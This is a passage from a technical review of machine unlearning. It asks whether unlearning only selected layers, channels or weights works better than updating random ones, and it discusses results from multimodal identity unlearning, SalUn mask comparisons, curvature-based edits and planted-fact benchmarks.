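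The study analyzed mislabeled examples as a group, so the model could still store each one in a few layers that vary from example to example. Changing any single layer would then affect only a small share of the examples.

### Names and faces in multimodal models

Despite those discouraging results, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) had more success choosing layers for unlearning in *Where Identity Lives*, a study of models that process both pictures and text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people, each with a photograph and facts such as a home city and occupation. They then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of these people, using three analyses to decide where to make changes.

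*Causal tracing* is used to find which parts of a model carry a person's identity when it answers a question. The researchers ask the model where the person in a photograph lives, then ask again with another person's photograph, which makes the correct answer for the first person less likely. They repeat the second run with one component's activity replaced by its activity from the first run, and measure how much of that answer's probability returns. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, feed-forward layers 7 to 12 mattered most for faces and layers 0 to 5 for names. Attention mattered mainly at the last token before the answer, in the middle and late layers.

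A component can carry information during a calculation without having stored it, so Ko and colleagues followed up with a *weight transplant*. They copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one, which had never seen the invented people, and measured how much the probability of the correct answers rose. Copying only the feed-forward weights gave about 80% of the increase from copying both feed-forward and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights gave 58%. These add up to more than 100%, so the two kinds of layer partly duplicate each other. Layers 8 to 15 added the most, and they overlap with the layers found for faces by causal tracing.

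Copying weights gives stronger evidence of storage than resetting them, because the copied weights supplied something the original model lacked. But some of what they supplied may not be knowledge about people. The score covers every word of an answer such as "The person currently resides in Munich, Germany", so copying weights that had learned only the benchmark's phrasing would also raise it. Measuring the increase on answers about people missing from the fine-tuning data would show how much of it comes from phrasing.

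The *interference analysis* compares two sets of diagonal Fisher values for the same photograph, one from questions about the person's life and one from questions about visible details such as hair color. If the two sets are similar, unlearning the person is more likely to damage the model's vision. The two sets were least similar in the language model's feed-forward layers, more similar in its attention layers and most similar in the parts that process the image.

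For unlearning, Ko and colleagues apply NPO only to the quarter of the feed-forward layers with the highest tracing scores, excluding the first two layers. The table shows results for another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when the task was to remove knowledge of 5% of the people. The numbers are the percentage of answers that a language model classified as containing a correct fact.

| Layers updated | People to forget | People to retain |
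|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| All language-model layers | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Feed-forward, highest tracing scores | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Feed-forward, middle scores | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Feed-forward, lowest scores | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Feed-forward, random | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, around the highest score | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Updating only the layers with the highest tracing scores made the model forget more of what it was meant to forget and retain more of the rest than updating all layers did. Ko and colleagues then added a term that trains the model to repeat its earlier answers about visible details in the same photographs. This reduced accuracy to 36.0% on questions about the forgotten people and left it at 74.9% on questions about the others. In a relearning test, they retrained the model on some of the forgotten people and asked it about the rest. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points,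 compared with 8.7 after ordinary NPO and 19.7 after gradient ascent.

Updating the random layers destroyed the model, which limits their use as a comparison. The table doesn't compare layers at equal amounts of forgetting, so a gentler update to the random layers might have been more selective. If the random sets included either of the first two layers, which the main method leaves out, that could also have contributed to the collapse. All the results come from one random seed.

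The selected layers were also almost the same for every group of people. Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing on four other groups of 25. Three groups gave the same seven layers, and the fourth differed by one layer. They conclude that the selection depends mostly on the model, not on the people to be forgotten. The selected layers seem to be where this model handles facts about people in general. They may be a good place to intervene, but selecting them doesn't locate the effect of any one person's data.

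The method worked less well on a larger forget set. When it was used to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B forget 10% of the people, the model's accuracy on questions about them fell only from 89% to 73%. The invented profiles may also make localization look easier than it would be for real people, since a model may learn about a real person from many web pages.

### Directions that run across many weights

All of these experiments look for memorization in layers, channels or neurons. It could instead lie in particular combinations of weights. In the earlier two-parameter example, the loss curved strongly when both parameters rose together and weakly when one rose as the other fell. Suppose the two weights are 0.7 and 0.3. They can be written as

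$$(0.7,\,0.3)=0.5\,(1,\,1)+0.2\,(1,\,-1)$$

If the second term holds the memorized information, removing it gives (0.5, 0.5), which changes both weights by the same amount. No mask that sets individual weights to zero would produce this result.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for such directions with K-FAC. Earlier research had linked memorized examples to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can make the model fail on them. Merullo and colleagues argue that memorization is instead linked to low curvature when curvature is averaged over a dataset. Each memorized example has its own sharp directions, but these hardly affect other data, so their average curvature is low. Directions that many examples share still have high curvature after averaging.

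If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of K-FAC's input and output-gradient matrices for a weight matrix $W$, and $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues, then

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$$

and the component $(i,j)$ has curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The method keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and removes the others. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, Merullo and colleagues edited the feed-forward weights of layers 23 to 25 and kept 60% of the curvature.

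The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns a mask over individual weights from examples of memorized text, and with SVD, a version of the edit that removes the smallest components of each matrix regardless of curvature. The middle columns show how often the model still reproduced a memorized passage exactly.

| Edit | Training text | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
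|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

The learned mask worked well on the kind of text it was trained on but left most of the quotations intact. Both edits to directions reduced recitation much more widely, but SVD did about as well as the curvature method on this model, so the table alone doesn't show that low curvature is what identifies memorization.

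Other results favor curvature more clearly. In a vision transformer trained with 10% wrong labels, the K-FAC edit reduced the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then gave 66.5% of the mislabeled pictures their true labels, up from 10.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The SVD edit reduced the wrong labels just as much, but only 58.9% of the pictures regained their true labels. Recovering the true label is a harder test than switching to any other label, because the network has to give roughly the answer that a retrained reference would give.

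The low-curvature directions contain more than memorized passages. After the edit, OLMo-2 kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning but only 66–74% on arithmetic and 74–86% on recalling facts without a source text. Recall fell most for rarely mentioned facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on some common kinds of fact barely changed.

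The edit also removes the same directions whichever examples someone wants to delete, because it uses average curvature over general data. Merullo and colleagues found the directions without memorized examples but used such examples to choose which layers to edit. To remove one person's data this way, a developer would have to distinguish that person's directions from those of every other rarely used fact, and all of these directions have low average curvature.

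## Unlearning with selected parameters against random ones

The rewinding and removal experiments give conflicting results on how concentrated memorization is. For unlearning, a more practical question is whether updating the weights selected by a score works better than updating the same number of random weights.

Most published results can't show whether updating selected parameters works better than updating random ones, because they compare complete methods, which can differ in their objective, step size and amount of tuning as well as in their mask. Running one method with and without its mask is a fairer comparison, but it still varies both which weights the method updates and how many.

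### What a random mask controls for

A random-mask control changes only which weights are updated and keeps the objective, training schedule and budget the same. If the selected weights do no better than random ones, the score didn't contribute to the result. If they do better, the choice mattered, although perhaps only because the selected weights were large or had large gradients.

A tie with a random mask is weaker evidence against a score when the budget is large. Suppose one channel of the cat-and-dog network, with ten parameters, holds everything the network learned from the forget set. With a 50% budget, a random mask contains five of the ten on average and misses all of them only about once in 3,000 draws. Changing five may be enough to disrupt the channel, so the random mask could tie with a perfect one. With a 10% budget, a random mask misses all ten about 31% of the time. SalUn's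 usual budget is 50%, which makes a random mask a strong baseline even if the score is accurate.

A random mask may also look worse than a selected one only because it changes the loss more slowly, as in the experiment by Stoehr and colleagues. Comparing the two masks after equal amounts of forgetting avoids this problem.

The main SalUn paper gives no numbers for the random mask that Fan and colleagues tried. *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation* (Zuo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two methods that slightly change some parameters and then fine-tune on the retain set. Top-K changes the parameters with the largest gradients, and Random-k changes randomly chosen ones. This comparison is not a random-mask control, because on a ResNet-18 Top-K changed 45 parameters and Random-k changed about 558,000, or 5% of the network.

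The table shows accuracy on the forget set, a random part of CIFAR-10, in percentages.

| Share of data forgotten | Top-K | Random-k | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.01 | 76.56 | 84.84 |
| 10% | 80.14 | 81.48 | 84.80 |
| 15% | 75.48 | 79.85 | 84.85 |
| 20% | 75.46 | 77.83 | 85.24 |

Both methods lowered accuracy below the reference in all four tests, and Random-k came closer to the reference than Top-K in three of them. Zuo and colleagues conclude that Top-K forgets most effectively because they count lower accuracy as better. Top-K also selects parameters using gradients from the training data in general, so it would select the same 45 parameters whichever pictures someone wanted to remove.

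### Four masks with the same objective

In July 2026, Habbati and colleagues published a much tighter comparison. They describe it as the first controlled test of SalUn's mask, although Torkzadehmahani and colleagues had already compared SalUn's selection with a random one at a single budget.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and made them forget one class at a time, covering all ten classes with three random seeds each. They did the same for ten of the classes in CIFAR-100. Every run used random labeling together with ordinary training on the retain set, for ten epochs with the same step size. Only the mask differed:

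- SalUn's mask, which selects the half of the weights with the largest forget-set gradients
- a random half of the weights
- the half with the highest diagonal Fisher importance on the forget set
- no mask, so that all the weights could change

Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% after unlearning with SalUn's mask, the random mask or no mask, so a test of outputs alone would have shown no difference between them. Habbati and colleagues instead used two main measures of the network's internal activity.

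*Prototype recovery* simulates an attacker who has five pictures of the forgotten class. The attacker runs them through the network and averages the network's activity just before the final classifier. This average, a list of 512 numbers, is called a prototype. The score is the share of new pictures from the class whose activity is closer to this prototype than to the other classes' prototypes. The *linear probe* here is trained on the same kind of activity, using labeled pictures from every class, including the forgotten one. Its score is the share of forgotten-class pictures it classifies correctly.

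The table shows prototype recovery in percentages. A high value means that the forgotten class is still easy to find inside the network.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

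On CIFAR-10, the four versions were within a point of each other and more than 50 points above the reference. The network gave most pictures of a forgotten class the same wrong label, whether it was unlearned with SalUn's mask, the random mask or no mask. Habbati and colleagues also tried budgets of 10%, 30% and 70% on three classes and found no consistent advantage for SalUn's mask.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two masks are equally good, because it may fail to find a difference simply because there are too few data. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points, chosen in advance because recovery varied by about 3 to 4 points between seeds. The masks count as equivalent only if one test rules out SalUn's mask being at least 5 points worse than the random mask and a second test rules out its being at least 5 points better.

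On CIFAR-10, every pair of masks passed this test on both measures. On CIFAR-100, every pair passed on the linear probe, where the largest difference was 0.6 points, but prototype recovery was inconclusive for SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask because the results varied so much from class to class. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes for a conclusive result.

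### How much the tie shows

The result is strong evidence that SalUn's mask didn't help random labeling remove a class from these networks' internal activity, but much weaker evidence that the mask selected the wrong weights.

One reason is that the unlearning objective achieved little. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with all the weights reduced prototype recovery only from 94.3% to 93.6%, compared with 41.5% for the reference. A mask only restricts an update, so even a perfect mask seems unlikely to have made this objective work.

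The linear probe also leaves little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, it recognized 98.0% of the forgotten class after unlearning with SalUn's mask, compared with 91.8% in the reference. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 92.5% and 87.4%. Even a network that has never seen a class develops features that separate that class from the others. The gap to the reference is 5 to 6 points, so two masks could pass a 5-point equivalence test even if one closed most of the gap. The masks differed by far less, which is better evidence for a tie than the test itself.

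Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 is the only measure that unlearning changed a lot, from 67.9% to between 25% and 28%. The equivalence test was inconclusive only for this measure.

The Fisher mask adds less than it seems to because it was almost the same as SalUn's mask, sharing about 91% of its weights with it on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because Habbati and colleagues squared the gradients of whole batches instead of single images, so opposite gradients could cancel, as they do in SalUn.

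The original networks trained for 182 epochs and the reference networks for 40, so some of the 50-point gap with the reference on CIFAR-10 could come from the shorter training. This doesn't affect the comparison between masks.

### Explaining the tie

Habbati and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the forget-set gradient is concentrated in the late layers before any mask is applied, so every mask ends up changing the same part of the network. On CIFAR-10, the last two of ResNet-18's four stages and the classifier contained about 92% of the squared gradient. The share was about 95% for retained data, so the pattern wasn't specific to the forgotten class. After unlearning, the activity of the first three stages stayed close to the original, and most of the change was in the fourth.

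But those late parts also contain about 94% of the network's weights. If every weight had the same average squared gradient, they would have 94% of the total, so a share of 92% isn't concentration in any useful sense. On CIFAR-100 the share was only 81%, less than their size would predict. The composition of SalUn's mask on CIFAR-10 shows the same thing:

| Part of the network | Share of all weights | Share of SalUn's mask | Share of the part's weights that SalUn selected |
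|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1.3% | 1.8% | 67% |
| Second stage | 4.7% | 6.1% | 65% |
| Third stage | 18.8% | 20.5% | 55% |
| Fourth stage | 75.1% | 71.5% | 48% |
| Classifier | 0.05% | 0.09% | 99% |

A random mask would select about 50% of each part of the network. Apart from the tiny classifier, SalUn's mask selects a larger share of the early stages than of the late ones. The gradient of the random-labeling objective is concentrated in the late parts, more strongly on CIFAR-10, where they had about 99% of it, than on CIFAR-100, where they had 89%.

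The second explanation is that the masks are not specific to a class. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between masks with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights that two masks share by the number that at least one of them selects. The index is 1 for identical masks and averages 1/3 for independent random masks that each select 50% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.397 between the masks of different classes and 0.395 between a class's mask and masks computed from the retain set. Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class.

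The numbers don't support that reading. An index of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance, so masks for different classes are nearly as different as two random masks. The paper's "specificity index" of about 0.1 measures how far the overlap exceeds chance, and either class-specific masks or very noisy ones would produce a low value. Computing masks from two separate halves of the same class would distinguish these cases, because only class-specific masks would agree across the halves.

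One result suggests that the masks weren't pure noise. When Habbati and colleagues gave the same pictures random labels and recomputed the mask, its overlap with the original was 0.674, or about 81% of the weights. SalUn's choice of weights seems to depend heavily on the pictures and less on their labels. But reusing the same pictures would also preserve any chance features of that sample, so this result doesn't replace a test on separate halves.

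They also report that, at every budget, SalUn's mask overlaps with an independent random mask exactly as much as expected by chance. This result is not evidence about SalUn, since any fixed mask would produce it. In a preliminary test on one class with one seed, a mask based on the difference between forget and retain gradients was no more specific by their index.

A simpler explanation for the tie is that random labeling doesn't depend on updating particular weights. It trains the network to produce new outputs, and updating half of the weights in every layer is probably more than enough for that.

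### Training only the early layers

Habbati and colleagues tested their first explanation directly with a mask that no gradient score would produce. It froze all the weights in the fourth stage and the classifier, so only the earlier parts, which have 24.8% of the weights, could change.

Unlearning with this mask reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, while accuracy on the retained classes stayed at the reference's level. It took slightly longer, typically two or three epochs on CIFAR-100 instead of one. Changing early weights changes the input to every later layer, so random labeling can work without changing the late weights. Habbati and colleagues accept that this result refutes the part of their account that says the late layers must change for a network to stop using a label.

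The other measures were mixed:

| Network | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-layer mask | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| SalUn's mask | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Retrained reference | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.4 |

The early-layer mask and SalUn's mask gave equivalent results on the linear probe. On CIFAR-100, however, the early-layer mask left prototype recovery 33.5 points higher than SalUn's did, and tripling the step size didn't help. So the part of the explanation that still holds is that lowering prototype recovery to the reference's level requires changing the late layers. Even then, the linear probe could still find the class, and Habbati and colleagues warn that an auditor relying on prototypes could mistake this for real removal.

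The choice of weights can therefore matter a great deal when it excludes a whole stage of the network, which a random mask never does. This fits the idea that SalUn and random masks tied because both left enough weights free to change in every stage, not because location is irrelevant.

These results all come from whole-class forgetting on small images with one architecture. Habbati and colleagues did not study forget sets of assorted examples, transformers, language models or diffusion models. They also say they do not dispute SalUn's reported results on outputs, including its closeness to the reference on random forget sets.

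### Cases in which a mask helped

*AMUN* (2025) tests unlearning on random forget sets, but without a random mask. Its objective, also called AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning), uses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. For each picture in the forget set, AMUN looks for the smallest alteration that changes the network's label, starting with a small limit and doubling it until one works. It then fine-tunes the network on the altered pictures with their wrong labels, along with any available original training data. Because the alterations are small, the new labels should change the network's behavior only near the forgotten pictures.

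The table shows the average gap to the retrained reference for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a stronger membership inference attack than the one in the SalUn paper. The last two columns show random labeling without and with SalUn's mask.

| Retain set available | Share forgotten | AMUN | AMUN with SalUn's mask | Random labeling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
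| Yes | 50% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| No | 10% | 1.94 | 1.77 | 4.31 | 4.11 |
| No | 50% | 2.51 | 2.00 | 4.29 | 4.40 |

Adding SalUn's mask to AMUN brought no benefit when the retain set was available. When the retain set was unavailable, the mask reduced the gap, clearly so when half of the data had to be forgotten. Most of that improvement was on the data the network was supposed to keep, where accuracy rose from 95.66% to 96.59%. Test accuracy rose from 89.43% to 89.98%. This makes sense, because ordinary training on retained data can repair unwanted damage, and without such data the mask is the only protection. But freezing a random half of the weights would also limit the damage, and *AMUN* doesn't include that comparison in its main results.

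In the last two columns, the mask reduces the average gap of random labeling from 1.74 to 1.44. In the SalUn paper, it reduced the gap from 7.15 to 1.15 when the forget set was 10% of CIFAR-10. The experiments differ in training, tuning and the attack, so this isn't an exact repetition, but it suggests that much of the original advantage depended on how Fan and colleagues set up or measured the unmasked version.

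The results with actual random masks are more favorable to selection. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested DEL, the channels it selected came much closer to the reference on the forget set than random channels did. Differences in the experiments could explain the disagreement with Habbati and colleagues. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues used a budget of 16% instead of 50%, so a random mask had less chance of including the important weights. They also measured accuracy on half-forgotten classes, which can vary with the mask, whereas accuracy on a fully forgotten class fell to zero regardless of the mask.

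Whether selected parameters work better than random ones may depend most on the unlearning objective. DEL resets the weights it selects, so the choice of weights determines what the network loses. Random labeling starts from the old values and can use whichever weights it is allowed to update to produce the new labels.

In language models, GRIN's gradient ratio and WAGLE's score also did better than random selection on TOFU, though WAGLE's advantage was large only under NPO. Both mainly improved what the model retained. A mask can do this by excluding weights that matter for the retained data, even if it does not isolate the weights that store the forgotten data.

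### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers working on model editing faced the same question earlier. Editing changes a single fact in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by rewriting a small set of weights. For the best-known methods, researchers chose those weights with the help of causal tracing, which Ko and colleagues later used for names and faces.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layers that causal tracing identifies. They could change a fact by editing layers far from where tracing located it. Some layers were better for editing than others, but the tracing results for a fact were almost no help in predicting the best layer to edit.

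This resembles the early-layer experiment. A model computes its answer over many layers, so an edit can override the answer at several points, regardless of where the original fact is stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact is stored where the edit was made. The best place to override a fact may not be the place that stores it, so the finding doesn't show that causal tracing was wrong about where facts are. The finding also concerns edits that install a new answer, which is easier than making a model resemble one that never learned the old answer.

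### Components that shift during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, propose another reason why localization might fail. A score describes the model before unlearning begins, but the update changes the model, so different components may matter by the end.

They studied this with circuit discovery, a family of methods that look for the smallest set of connected components that can reproduce a model's behavior on a task. A component here is a single weight matrix in an attention head or feed-forward layer. The main experiments trained the language model Mistral-7B on one task while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of update:

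- training all the components
- training only the 800 that circuit discovery had identified at the start
- training 800 random ones, with the same proportions of attention and feed-forward components

On arithmetic, the 800 identified components gave clearly better accuracy than the full model, but no substantial advantage over the random ones. Without the random control, this would have looked like a success for localization. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benefit came from having fewer parameters to train. Accuracy on arithmetic changed little as the number of components varied from 500 to 4,000, staying between 0.71 and 0.76 for identified components and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random ones. The paper reports the best results for the identified components at 3,000 to 3,500, but a selection that large includes nearly 80% of the model's components.

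Two unlearning experiments tested whether the type of task matters. One removed biological knowledge, using the WMDP-Bio questions. The other removed induction, the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". In the table, forgetting is one minus accuracy on the target task, and retention is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Task | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
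|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| | Identified | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| | Identified | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For biological knowledge, the identified components did better than random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. For induction, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues explain that knowledge depends mostly on feed-forward layers, whose role changes little during training, so components identified earlier are still useful targets. Skills such as induction, they say, depend mostly on attention, whose role changes more. In both tasks, they measured more circuit change in attention than in feed-forward components.

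The pattern fits their explanation, but it is a small difference between two tasks. The measure of change could also be misleading, because it adds up the differences between circuits found before and after training, so errors in finding the circuits count as change. Circuits found from different samples of the same data agreed less for attention than for feed-forward components, so noise may account for some of the apparent change in attention.

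Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the important components shift during training. Chen and colleagues first trained the whole model, identified the important components afterward, then returned to the original model and trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked substantially better than using the components identified at the start. The method is impractical because it requires the full training run that localization was supposed to avoid. But the result suggests that the choice of components can matter, and that a model's state before the update may not be enough to choose them well.

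Chen and colleagues also suggest that gradient-based scores might anticipate these changes better than other methods, because gradients give the direction in which training will first move the model. Their evidence is that circuits for arithmetic changed less when they selected components with WAGLE (1.31) or DEPN (1.29) than with one of the circuit-based methods (1.55). But another circuit-based method, which also relies on gradients, scored 1.27, and the gradient-based selections were no better by this measure than random selections of different sizes, which scored between 1.21 and 1.41.

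## Models with known storage locations

Checking a gradient-based mask against another localization method is circular, because both may make the same error. Suppose SalUn's score and the diagonal Fisher both pick channel one of the cat-and-dog network for the hairless cat, but only because that channel responds strongly to every photograph. If we treated one score's choice as the true location, the other score would pass the test, and a third method that found the right channel would fail.

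*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) works without a known storage location. It uses Fisher and Hessian estimates to test whether unlearning changes a model more around the forgotten concept than around closely related knowledge that should stay. This can reveal collateral damage, but an update could pass the test and still miss the weights that store the concept.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the location before the model learns the data. If they train a model on certain facts while freezing all but a chosen set of parameters, they know which parameters those facts changed. Dankers and Titov checked their methods this way on whole layers, and other researchers have since applied the approach to neurons and single weights.

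### Finding planted sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted sentences in the feed-forward layers of four language models. Such a layer produces its output by adding up vectors:

$$o=\sum_i h_i v_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its *value vector*, a column of weights that determines what the neuron adds to the output. Finding the right value vectors therefore means finding the right neurons.

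The 156 sentences defined things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested how many of the chosen neurons each of five methods could find:

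- *Activations* multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient while a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, as DEPN does.
- *Zero-Out* silences one neuron at a time and measures the effect.
- *Slimming* and *Hard Concrete*, both adapted from network pruning, learn a mask over all the neurons at once while trying to keep the memorized text intact with as few neurons as possible.

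All five methods did far better than random guessing, and the two pruning methods did best. With 0.1% of the neurons planted and each method allowed to name 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. Random guessing would find 0.5% of them. However, if a method names five times as many neurons as were planted, only 16% of the neurons it names are correct at 80% recall.

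### Deleting memorized text

Chang and colleagues built a deletion benchmark to test whether the methods work on text that a model memorized in ordinary training, which can't be tested with planted sentences. They took passages that the models could reproduce, silenced the neurons that each method had selected for one passage, and measured how many tokens of that passage and of the other memorized passages the model still predicted correctly. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after silencing 0.5% of the neurons.

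| Method | Target passage, GPT2-XL | Other passages, GPT2-XL | Target passage, Pythia-6.9B | Other passages, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated gradients did less damage to the other passages than Hard Concrete here, but it also removed less of the target passage. When Hard Concrete silenced 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, it lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target passage and 3.8 on the others. So it achieved nearly the same trade-off as integrated gradients with a fifth as many neurons. Chang and colleagues suggest that the pruning methods do better because they consider many neurons together. Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect directly,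 but those single effects didn't reliably predict the effect of silencing many neurons at once.

Some of the damage was to related texts. Silencing the neurons for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses, and passages from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. The method may have picked the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. The deletion benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows where the passages are stored.

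Chang and colleagues also silenced the same number of neurons, about 300, in a single layer of GPT2-XL. This erased much less of the target passage than silencing neurons across all the layers, except in layer 1, where it also badly damaged the other passages. The result suggests that the model stores each passage across many layers, although redundancy between layers could also explain it.

The two benchmarks ranked the methods in roughly the same order, so methods that were better at locating planted sentences also tended to be better at locating naturally memorized ones. But of the methods tested, only integrated gradients is close to the scores that unlearning methods use. Neither benchmark tests the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which SalUn, DEL and WAGLE depend on.

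### Existing scores against random value vectors

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined scores including WAGLE and MemFlex, two of those that compare forgotten with retained data. The first part of the study compares the scores with random selection in models whose true storage locations are unknown. In the second part, Lee and colleagues planted the facts themselves, so the locations are known.

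In both parts, Lee and colleagues tested LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, with 10% of the questions as the forget set. For the first part, they scored all the value vectors with Activations, MemFlex or WAGLE, then applied NPO to the top 10%. As a control, they applied NPO to a random 10%.

They took care to compare the masks at equal amounts of forgetting. For each mask, they chose a step size that took forgetting almost to completion, then mixed the resulting parameters $\theta$ with the original ones $\theta_o$:

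$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives a series of models that forget progressively more. Lee and colleagues calculated each model's extraction strength on the forget and retain sets. The area under the curve of retention against forgetting summarizes the trade-off, and a larger area is better. They also used TOFU's forget quality, which measures how closely a model resembles one that never learned the forget set, at the point where general performance had fallen to 95% of its original value. Forget quality values closer to zero are better.

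| Value vectors updated | Trade-off area, LLaMA | Forget quality, LLaMA | Trade-off area, OLMo | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column, though some margins are tiny. WAGLE's area on LLaMA is within one standard deviation of the random result (0.005). On OLMo, the gaps are much larger than the variation between random masks.

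Random vectors needed six times the step size used for the vectors that WAGLE or Activations selected. At the same step size, the random mask would probably have produced much less forgetting and appeared to fail, as it did in Stoehr and colleagues' experiment.

WAGLE scores single weights and MemFlex scores whole modules, so Lee and colleagues had to adapt both methods to score value vectors. For WAGLE, they averaged the scores of all the weights in a vector. The original method ranks weights by the absolute size of their scores, but averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel, which could have hidden some important vectors.

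To check, they ran WAGLE in its original form on LLaMA, with a budget of 80% of individual weights. Its trade-off area was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for random weights, and its forget quality was −13.54, compared with −11.40. In two other tests, one with a budget of 5% of value vectors and one with a different unlearning objective, WAGLE had a very slightly larger area than random selection but worse forget quality.

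In their own tests, Jia and colleagues found that WAGLE clearly outperformed a random mask with the same objective and benchmark, mostly in what the model retained. They used an older LLaMA model and compared the masks at a single point, without matching the amount of forgetting. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Unlearning where the facts were planted

These results leave open whether localization is useless or the scores are bad. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right answer:

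1. They fine-tuned all the parameters of a model on the retain set. The result is also the retrained reference, since it has never seen the forget set.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point. One run could change only the planted vectors, which amounts to an oracle mask. The other could change only a different random 10%.

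They repeated this with five random seeds and four objectives: NPO, WGA, DPO and RMU. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts with high confidence. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer, and RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random direction. The table gives the trade-off areas.

| Objective | LLaMA, random | LLaMA, oracle | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle |
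|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle mask did better than the random mask in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. On forget quality, it did better in five of eight. None of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). The two masks also performed similarly in a smaller test on the fake personal data in LUME, with areas of 0.482 for the oracle mask and 0.473 for the random one.

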